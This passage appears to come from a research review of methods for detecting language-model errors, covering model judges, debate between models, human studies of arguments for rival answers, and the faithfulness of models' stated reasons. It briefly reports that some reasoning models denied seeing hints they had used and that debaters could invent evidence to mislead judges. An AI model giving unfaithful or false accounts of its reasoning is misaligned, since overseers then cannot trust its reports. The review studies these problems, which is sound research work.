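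They also tried adding each of five one-sentence instructions to the prompt of ten of the judges. The best two were instructions to be conservative about accepting the answer and to work out their own answer first. The conservative instruction increased rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms and the answer-first instruction by 13%, so a rejection rate of 30% would become roughly 38% or 34%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of 1.0 point for InternVL3.5 8B, so a user would have to test it on their own judge.

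### Rewriting justifications so that errors show

Another approach is to rewrite the justification before the judge reads it. Zhu and colleagues did this with justifications from three small models, keeping the answers fixed. The table shows the range of changes in the balanced score.

| Rewrite | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Style only (numbered steps, formal wording or shorter text) | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
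| Cross-checked against alternative solutions | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Fact-checked by a stronger model | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Better style did not reliably help, and on GSM8K all three styles made errors harder to catch for every model. In the cross-check, a model compared the original response with several alternative solutions, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the justification to mark the doubtful steps. This worked in mathematics, where different attempts often expose a mistake. But it backfired for Tulu on TruthfulQA, where the judges' success on wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 0.420 to 0.195, probably because the alternatives shared the same misconception and their agreement made the error look sound.

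Factual questions needed information from outside the model. A small model split each justification into separate claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the small model added those notes to the text. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the judges' success on wrong answers they had first accepted rose from 0.293 to 0.509. However, someone with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask it the question directly, and Zhu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. Claim-by-claim checking makes more sense when the checker is a search engine or database that can look up facts but can't answer the whole question.

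They also tried adding hedged wording to the model's least confident answers. Hedging every answer or none worked best in most settings, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Hedging predicted the right option in IBE-Eval, where the models produced the hedges themselves, but here the hedges were based on the model's confidence scores, which were poor at identifying its errors.

### When the judge already has the evidence

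A judge may not need the justification if it can read the evidence. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested this on 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an answer and a justification, then acted as judge in a separate call. As judge, it read the passages and the proposed answer, gave its own final answer, and assessed whether the proposed answer had support. Only the justification changed between versions.

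The first three columns of figures show how often the judge's final answer was correct. The last shows how often its verdict on support differed from the one it gave with the original justification.

| Justification | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 69% | 78% | 3–14% |
| Original | 52.0% | 68% | 77% | – |
| Paraphrase | 51.5% | 68% | 77% | 1–4% |
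| A key name, date or relation swapped | 48.0% | 68% | 66% | 34–55% |
| Altered to imply another answer | 48.5% | 62% | 60% | 35–51% |

The original justifications made almost no difference to the final answers, but justifications altered to include false details changed many verdicts on support. Part of this effect comes from the prompt, which asked the judge to check the justification. Without that instruction, the altered versions changed 10–22% of verdicts. Zhang and Wu also found factual errors in 11 of 100 unaltered justifications.

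A judge should lower its score when a justification contains a false detail, but the answer may still be right. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the answer, the justification and the two together. When a detail in the justification was swapped, the judge rated the answer as supported in 90% of cases, but it rated the justification as accurate in only 12%, and its overall verdict was favourable in only 12%. A single score for "support" can therefore drop because of an error in the justification for a right answer, which would cause a false alarm in a check based on the strength gap. Asking about the answer and the justification separately avoids this.

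The judge also missed many false details. Of 42 altered justifications that a human audit confirmed as false, it accepted 16, and in 13 other cases it rejected a right answer because of the bad justification. A person who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed ten altered justifications that the judge had accepted, and rejected or was unsure about nine.

When Zhang and Wu used a DeepSeek model that reasons at length as the judge, false details changed only 2–8% of its verdicts. They suggest that the model works out for itself what the passages support and largely disregards the justification. Such a judge is hard to mislead, but if it ignores the justifications, scoring them adds little to scoring the answers alone.

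### Side by side or one after the other

Measuring the strength gap requires comparing arguments, and the format of the comparison affects how easily a judge abandons a right answer. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80% of its right answers when the rival argument came as a user's rebuttal, but 43% when it read both arguments side by side. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 24% and 13%. Of the eight models tested, only GPT-4o mini abandoned right answers more often when it read the arguments side by side.

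They recommend presenting a disagreement as a fresh evaluation instead of a challenge. That is good advice, but it improves the judge's choices less than those figures suggest, because the models also abandoned fewer of their wrong answers when they saw the answers side by side. On average, the models separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both formats. In the side-by-side format, individual models chose correctly 59% to 68% of the time. Like plausible explanations, the format mainly affected how readily the judge accepted what it read.

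That readiness matters when most of the original answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge switches answers at the average rates Kim and Khashabi report. After rebuttals, it would abandon about 41 right answers and correct at most 7 wrong ones. In the side-by-side format, it would abandon 28 and correct at most 6. A user who adopted the judge's choices would lose accuracy with either format, though much less with side-by-side.

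Debates between several models make judgment harder to measure, because the text grows with each round and the models drift towards the majority view. *Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the best-supported justification for each answer and tests whether a model can choose between them. On knowledge questions, models readily accepted plausible misinformation. On reasoning questions, they showed some ability to judge, though it was fragile under pressure. This fits the results from rewriting justifications, where comparing solutions exposed errors in mathematics but catching factual errors required an outside check.

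A judge can also compare long arguments at the point where they diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that arranges several models' reasoning as a tree and compares the branches at critical disagreements. A judge that reads only the disputed step sees less of the fluent text that could sway it.

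### Order, independence and what remains untested

The table lists four ways to set up a judge for the strength gap and the most relevant test of each.

| Arrangement | Tested on arguments for rival answers? |
|---|---|
| Average over both orders | Yes, with GPT-3.5 |
| Show all the arguments together | Yes, on several models |
| Use an independent judge | Partly: a stronger judge helped, but independence was not separated from ability |
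| Check each factual claim | No, only on the argument for the chosen answer |

The order in which views are presented can matter a great deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues improved the results of debates between models by up to 22% on reasoning tasks by placing the true view last. A user who doesn't know which view is true can't do that, but can average over different orders, as T³ does.

The case for an independent judge is less settled. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote all the answers in Cai and colleagues' main test, was also one of the 14 judges. With no explanations, it rejected only 18% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any judge. But it also rejected only 7% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.54, the same as the d′ calculated from the average rates. It was more lenient towards its own answers but not noticeably worse at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. A judge from another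 model family may still catch more misconceptions. A fair test would give both judges the same justifications and match them for accuracy.

An independent judge must also be capable enough to follow the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. On code, logic and mathematics, debate led to better judgments only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability.

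Model judges also may not reliably predict what people would find convincing. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht et al., 2025) compared model and human ratings of debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgment differed substantially from people's.

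## Studies of people who weigh reasons for and against an answer

More than forty years ago, psychologists tried a version of this method by having people write down reasons for and against their own answers. More recent experiments give people arguments for rival answers, written by a model or another person, and test whether they then choose the correct answer more often.

### Reasons against one's own answer

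In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence supporting the answer they have picked and neglect evidence against it. To test this, they gave students general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The students picked an option and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. For another ten questions, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each option, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7.

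Among the 68 students in the analysis, listing reasons lowered average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7% and raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

A second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. The 200 participants chose an answer, then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. The calibration score in the table is the average squared difference between stated probability and accuracy, so lower is better.

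| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | With reasons | Calibration score without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Calibration scores improved by 0.006 when people wrote a contradicting reason, and by the same amount when they wrote one reason of each kind. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons improve calibration, because only the first change was statistically significant. Since the two changes were the same size, there is little evidence that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. There is clearer evidence that a supporting reason does nothing by itself, presumably because people already think of such reasons without being told to.

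People can be better calibrated without being able to tell which of their answers are wrong. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people's confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and 0.00 with the strength of their first reason for the rejected one. Writing counter-reasons seems to have lowered people's confidence in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt. The re-run of T³ similarly had a low calibration error but a poor AUROC.

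A strength gap calculated from the students' own ratings might have used the information they ignored. Koriat and colleagues related those ratings to the students' choices and confidence, but not to whether the answers were right, which would have been the most relevant comparison.

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) raised a related doubt in *Categorical Confidence*. They suggested that the few methods known to reduce overconfidence may have hinted to people how to respond without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

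### The difficulty of finding counter-reasons

People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 told to write a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, much as Gemini 1.0 explained its own answer when told to justify another. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration remained significant with them included. Even people who wrote one reason of each kind often gave a contradicting reason that only qualified the supporting one.

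In "Considering the opposite" (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested two instructions on people who held firm views on the death penalty and read studies with conflicting results. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't stop them from favouring the studies that agreed with them. It worked better to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

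Asking people for more counter-reasons can increase their bias. In 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. Thinking of other possible outcomes usually reduces this bias, but having to list ten increased it. People apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the event could hardly have turned out otherwise.

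People can use the difficulty of finding reasons for an answer as a sign that it has little support, but the sign is fallible, because ten reasons may be hard to find even for a good answer. A language model may have no counterpart to this feeling of difficulty. It produces a tenth argument for Monroe by the same process as the first. The model is therefore unlikely to become more confident because counter-arguments were hard to find, but it also lacks the warning a person gets when an answer is hard to argue for.

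The text might still show signs of difficulty, such as hedging, if the prompt doesn't forbid it. People who read a model's arguments don't get the warning that comes from struggling to find reasons either, because they didn't have to look for any.

### Fact-checking with one side or both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 online workers 20 claims each to mark as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. Each worker saw one of five things:

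- the claim alone
- ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program
- a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5
- the passages and the explanation together
- two texts by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false

GPT-3.5 always had the ten passages in its prompt, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when GPT-3.5 was right and when it was wrong. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, a person who judged the claim correctly had in effect rejected its answer. The last column gives d′, calculated from these averages, which again separates discrimination from leniency.

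| What people saw | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

When the model was wrong, people given a one-sided explanation did worse than people given no help. Arguments for both sides undid much of this harm, raising accuracy from 35% to 56%, but they also lowered it from 87% to 73% when the model was right. People's ability to distinguish the model's errors from its correct answers, measured by d′, was almost the same with a one-sided explanation (0.74) as with both arguments (0.76). The second argument therefore mainly made people less willing to accept the model's verdict. Since the model was usually right, overall accuracy was about 69% with both arguments,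 compared with 74% with the one-sided explanation.

People made better judgments with the passages than with the pair of arguments, though the difference was not statistically significant. The passages also took longer to read, with people spending 2.5 minutes on each claim, compared with 1.0 minute with the one-sided explanation.

Many readers used something like the strength gap without being told to. In 41.8% of their notes on how they decided, people who saw both arguments compared how convincing the two sides were. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for the claim repeated "third" and cited Wikipedia, while the argument against it gave the correct rank, fifth. The two arguments looked equally well sourced, and some readers believed the wrong one.

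In another 26.9% of the notes, people reported that both texts supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 had sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, and readers took this as a clue. This clue will be rarer with newer models that argue for whichever side the prompt assigns, so showing people arguments for both sides might produce worse results today.

### How far an argument moves a rating

Si and colleagues asked for a verdict on each claim. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much an argument changes the rating of a single answer, which is closer to how a judge would calculate the strength gap. They took 100 everyday questions from two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, and used the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer. One question asks where a person without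 a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" is that it is quiet and private, and the argument against it is that people often share bedrooms.

People and 17 models rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average change from ratings given without any argument, with the two benchmarks weighted equally.

| Raters and answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
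|---|---|---|---|
| People, right answer | −0.35 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| People, wrong answer | +0.46 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| OpenAI models, right answer | +0.26 | −1.72 | −0.57 |
| OpenAI models, wrong answer | +0.96 | −0.75 | +0.21 |
| Other models, right answer | +0.37 | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Other models, wrong answer | +0.87 | −0.46 | +0.26 |

The results in the first column count against the strength gap, because arguments for an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Without arguments, people rated right answers 1.85 points higher than wrong ones on average. With an argument for each answer, the difference was 1.04. It fell from 1.90 to 1.20 for OpenAI's models and from 1.16 to 0.66 for the others. One reason is that a right answer already rated above 4 has little room to rise.

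That ceiling can't explain why a supporting argument lowered people's ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious. When people read that an obvious answer is "plausible", they may conclude that it is only plausible.

Right answers still scored higher on average in every condition, so the ratings kept some information. A smaller average difference doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUROC, because the spread of the ratings may also have changed. But the result is a reason to have the judge rate how plausible each answer seems before reading any justification, and to check that the justifications improve on those ratings.

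### Debates about a story

Reading-comprehension questions allow a cleaner test of opposing arguments, because the story determines which answer is right. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to search the story and answer. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

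Judges did best with the quotations alone. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit, and a quarter of the judges who replied to a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A model's justifications also didn't help the 19 students in the small check.

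One possible explanation was that the arguments included no rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rebuttal for each side. Its 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7% with both rounds of arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without arguments. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, they were wrong on 13.3% of questions with arguments and 13.7% without. None of these differences was significant.

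The arguments gave some indication of which answers were right. Two annotators rated the quality of a sample of them, and arguments for right answers scored higher on average. But the average across all the arguments was above 7 out of 10, so the arguments for wrong answers were often good too.

A later experiment with the same collection of stories found a large benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. Unlike the judges, the models could read the story. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches, and the judges were told to trust only those.

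| Help given to the judge | People | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, right half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The comparison with no help overstates what arguments can do, because the judges without help had no quotations either. Parrish and colleagues gave quotations to both groups they compared. Debate's 10-point advantage over a single adviser is better evidence, since the adviser could also quote the story. In debates without questions from the judge, people's confidence in their judgments also helped to find errors. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

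Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive arguments make judges less accurate, using models as the judges. They had each debater write several versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the selection improved the arguments for right answers more than those for wrong ones. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. The debate result is the best evidence so far that the signal can persist as arguments become more persuasive, at least when readers see both sides.

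But the experiment's conditions favoured the truth. The debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, which newer models may not do. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. A short story also leaves less room for obfuscated arguments than a technical proof, because one quotation can often settle a dispute.

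### Contested and unfamiliar claims

People start with fixed opinions on many real questions, but not on questions about a story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether factual claims were true, before and after talking to either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The models had reference sources to cite. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side.

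| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Confidence judgments were also better after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after talking to the adviser.

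When the adviser gave a single argument against a person's first answer and for one they had rejected, people gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. The models in Kim and Khashabi's tests behaved much the same way when challenged with one opposing argument. For debates, Rahman and colleagues' results imply rates of about 45% for wrong answers and 15% for right ones. Hearing both sides made people less likely to switch, and the difference between the rates grew from 24 points to 30. Unlike the paired arguments in fact-checking, debate seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as changing how readily they accepted an argument.

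A similar experiment with a newer model gave weaker results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers told each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

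Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy would therefore have risen even if people had only become unsure and guessed, and less than half of the 16-point gain is above the 50% mark. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after a debate than after an adviser, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

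Combining judgments worked somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence again helped identify reliable judgments. In a pool of people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

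Models that judged the same debates gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Google's small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

### Evidence and rebuttal

The table compares the experiments in which people saw arguments for both sides. "Without" means accuracy in the most similar condition with no arguments, or the same people's accuracy before they read any.

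| Experiment | Could readers see the source? | Quotations | Replies between sides | Accuracy without and with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | No | Unchecked | No | 59%, about 69% |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | For 90 seconds | From the story, in both conditions | No | No clear change |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | For up to 5 minutes | From the story, in both conditions | Yes | 74.8%, 72.2% |
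| Khan and colleagues | No | Checked, with arguments only | Yes | 60%, 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Citations | Yes | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | None required | Yes | 41.3%, 57.6% |

Differences in access to the source best fit the pattern of results. Arguments helped people who had no other way to get the information, but not people who already had the story and relevant quotations. A model's justifications are therefore most likely to help when its user can't look up the answer, but an invented fact is also hardest to catch in those cases.

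Checked quotations probably account for much of Khan and colleagues' unusually large gain. Model judges were less accurate without the quotations, because debaters could lie more easily, and more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat this test on people, but Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did best with quotations alone.

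Separate justifications never answer each other, but this may matter less than the theory of debate suggests. Adding counter-arguments didn't help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds of debate. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to human judges' accuracy.

People seem to value evidence over explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to rely on a model's verdicts about factual claims or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and most often named these as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the model also gave a written explanation, and returned to them mainly when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. A fluent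 justification for a wrong answer may therefore not prompt people to check the documents. A tool that shows justifications for rival answers could reduce this risk by putting the relevant passage next to each claim, so that people can check it without an extra step.

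## Whether stated reasons for rejecting an answer drive the choice

A user can ask a model why it rejected an answer, instead of asking it to argue for that answer. The reply is a claim about the model's own choice, and it is *faithful* if the stated reason influenced that choice. A false reason might show that the model rejected the answer by mistake, and a reason that had no influence might mean that the model had poor grounds for the answer it chose.

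### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi found a way to test a stated reason without a judge. When a model says it ruled out a candidate because the candidate's profile lacks some fact, the experimenter adds that fact to the profile and asks the question again.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was given short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall* (1921) and gave the reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. It never mentioned *The Subterraneans*. The table shows what the model chose in five fresh conversations.

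| Added sentence | Edited profile | New choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| An irrelevant line about Chilean football | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| An irrelevant line about Chilean football | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

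The sentence about the death was false, because it came from another film's profile with the title swapped. That doesn't invalidate the test, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile left this information out. In this case the stated reason did affect the choice. It also misled the model, since *The Hole in the Wall* isn't one of the two films in the question.

The effect was small over many questions. The first of three designs in Rastogi's largest run used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates per question. In 25 cases, the relevant sentence made the model switch to the rival it had named and the irrelevant one did not, while the reverse happened in 7 cases. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), but it excludes cases where both sentences had the same effect. Across the roughly 380 cases, the relevant sentence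 produced only 18 more switches than the irrelevant one, or about 5 percentage points.

The result did not replicate on three other models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen. The counts were 10 and 6, giving an odds ratio of 1.67 with an interval from 0.61 to 4.59, which is compatible with both no effect and the original effect. When the first three models chose among six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The difference was in the same direction in all three designs, so a small real effect seems more likely than none. However, the relevant sentences also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. In the one-third of cases where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio for the first design fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

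### The effect of placement

In tests with six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the rival the model had named or to a candidate it hadn't mentioned. In 36 cases the model switched to the edited candidate only when that was the named rival, and in 9 cases only when it was the unmentioned candidate (odds ratio 4.00). This was the strongest result, and it did not depend on what the sentence said. The effect remained when Rastogi left out any one model.

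The most likely explanation is that, when asked what it ruled out, the model names its second choice, which a small disturbance can push into first place. Before any edit, the named rival had an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned candidate. But when Rastogi measured the probability of the edited candidate instead of the final choice, the difference between the two places was reversed, and none of three possible explanations for this held up.

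If the rival answer a model names is usually its runner-up, asking what it ruled out is useful even when its stated reason is not. For an open question, this may be an easy way to find the rival answer most worth arguing for.

A program that automates such a test can misread the replies, so its readings should be checked. An early version of Rastogi's program mistook the option a model had just rejected for the model's choice in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked. That mistake would have raised the number of significant comparisons from four to six.

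Another test of a model's account of its choice is to ask what change to the input would reverse its answer. For example, a model that rates a patient as high risk might say it would have answered "low risk" if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the changes leading models proposed almost always reversed the answer, but were usually far larger than necessary. A large change shows that the model can recognise a clear case for the other answer, but it doesn't show which fact decided the original answer. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour.

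### Reasons that the text refutes

Some stated reasons are false. The profile refuted about 32% of specific rejections, a figure that appears to come from a pilot with three models and 40 questions. The rate was almost the same whether the model volunteered the reason (31.6%) or gave it on request (31.8%). Asking for reasons raised the share of questions with a specific rejection from 20.8% to 72.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 68%.

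Error detection depends on whether false reasons accompany wrong answers more often than right ones, which Rastogi doesn't report. Suppose a false reason accompanied 50% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones, which would fit an overall rate of about 32%. Treating a false reason as a sign of a wrong answer would then give an AUROC of 0.63.

The model ruled out the right answer in 18.8% of the questions attempted. Finding a false reason would be most useful in these cases, because correcting it could lead the model to the right answer. Rastogi left these cases out of the inserted-fact test, so the results can't show whether supplying a missing fact helps a model correct its errors.

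### Choosing by elimination

Reasons for rejection are also less useful if models reason badly about why an option is wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested this with two-option questions about science and everyday life. They asked seven models to pick the right option or, in a separate task, the wrong one. With two options these tasks are logically equivalent, but on all four datasets every model was less accurate at picking the wrong option. The smaller models often did worse than guessing.

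When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, direct answering and elimination led to the same answer on 76% to 86% of questions, depending on the dataset. When it answered the direct question twice, its two answers matched on 95% to 98%. In most of the failed eliminations that Balepur and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning was faulty or didn't justify the rejection, and sometimes the model argued that the option was right.

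Sometimes the only reason to reject an answer is that another answer is correct. For example, to explain why 2 + 2 × 2 is not 4, one has to work out that it is 6. The reason for rejecting 4 is the same as the reason for choosing 6, so it adds no new evidence.

Balepur and colleagues suggest using agreement between the two methods as a measure of confidence. In their two-option setting, exactly one method is right whenever they disagree. Because direct answers were more accurate overall, they must have been right in more than half of the disagreements. Flagging every disagreement would therefore produce more false alarms than correctly flagged errors, though the flagged answers could still be wrong more often than the rest.

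Newer models are much better at eliminating wrong options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested how well 31 models could list every wrong option for a question. A model's score on each question is the share of wrong options it listed, or zero if it also listed the right one. The table shows average scores for five of the models on grade-school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Elimination score |
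|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| GPT-5 | 0.980 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.981 | 0.904 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.885 | 0.142 |

A model can score low because it is cautious as well as because it is confused, since the Llama models were reluctant to eliminate any answer. *Check The Scoreboard* also counted how often a model eliminated the same answer it chose when asked directly. Within a model family, larger models and models that reason before answering generally contradicted themselves less, so checking for these contradictions would catch fewer errors in a strong model.

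Elimination is also hard for models that answer questions about pictures. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) told two small open models to reject three of four options and took the remaining one as the answer. This lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on one set of bird photographs from 64.9% to 52.8%. The models' reasons for rejecting options usually sounded plausible but had no consistent basis in the picture or the text.

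### Asking for the correct and the incorrect answers

In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) asked models which of several answers were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. One question was to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly answered 9. When asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11, rejecting its own answer and implying that 7 and 8 were correct.

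Their score compares the set of answers the model called correct with the set it didn't call incorrect:

inconsistency = 100 × (1 − 2 × options in both sets / total size of the two sets)

In the GPT-4 example, the sets {9} and {7, 8} have nothing in common, so the score is 100. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, the second set would have been {7, 8, 9} and the score would have been 50, even though the model hadn't rejected its own answer. Both contradictions and incomplete lists raise the score, so it is not the percentage of questions with a contradiction.

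The score, averaged over three sets of questions about mathematics and equations, was 40 for GPT-4, 60 for Qwen2.5 72B, 69 for Mixtral 8x22B, 73 for Llama 3.3 70B, 75 for Falcon 40B and 80 for Llama 3 8B. The word "incorrect" seems to be part of the problem. Models with higher scores tended to make more mistakes on a reading test about negation, with a correlation of 0.67 across the six models. Reminding GPT-4 that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones lowered its score.

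Ahn and Yin also tried accepting an answer only when both prompts supported it. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-4's accuracy to 82.0%, from 79.5% with self-consistency, and GPT-4o's to 86.6%, from 85.3%. Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing. The reversed question therefore gives strong models some extra information, but these experiments tested its use for choosing answers, not for detecting errors.

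### Good reasons for contradictory answers

A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced its answer. The best-known early evidence is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers in that study, but their written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In later tests, some reasoning models denied seeing a hint they had used.

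Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found a similar problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" 99% of the time, typically on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" 63% of the time, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

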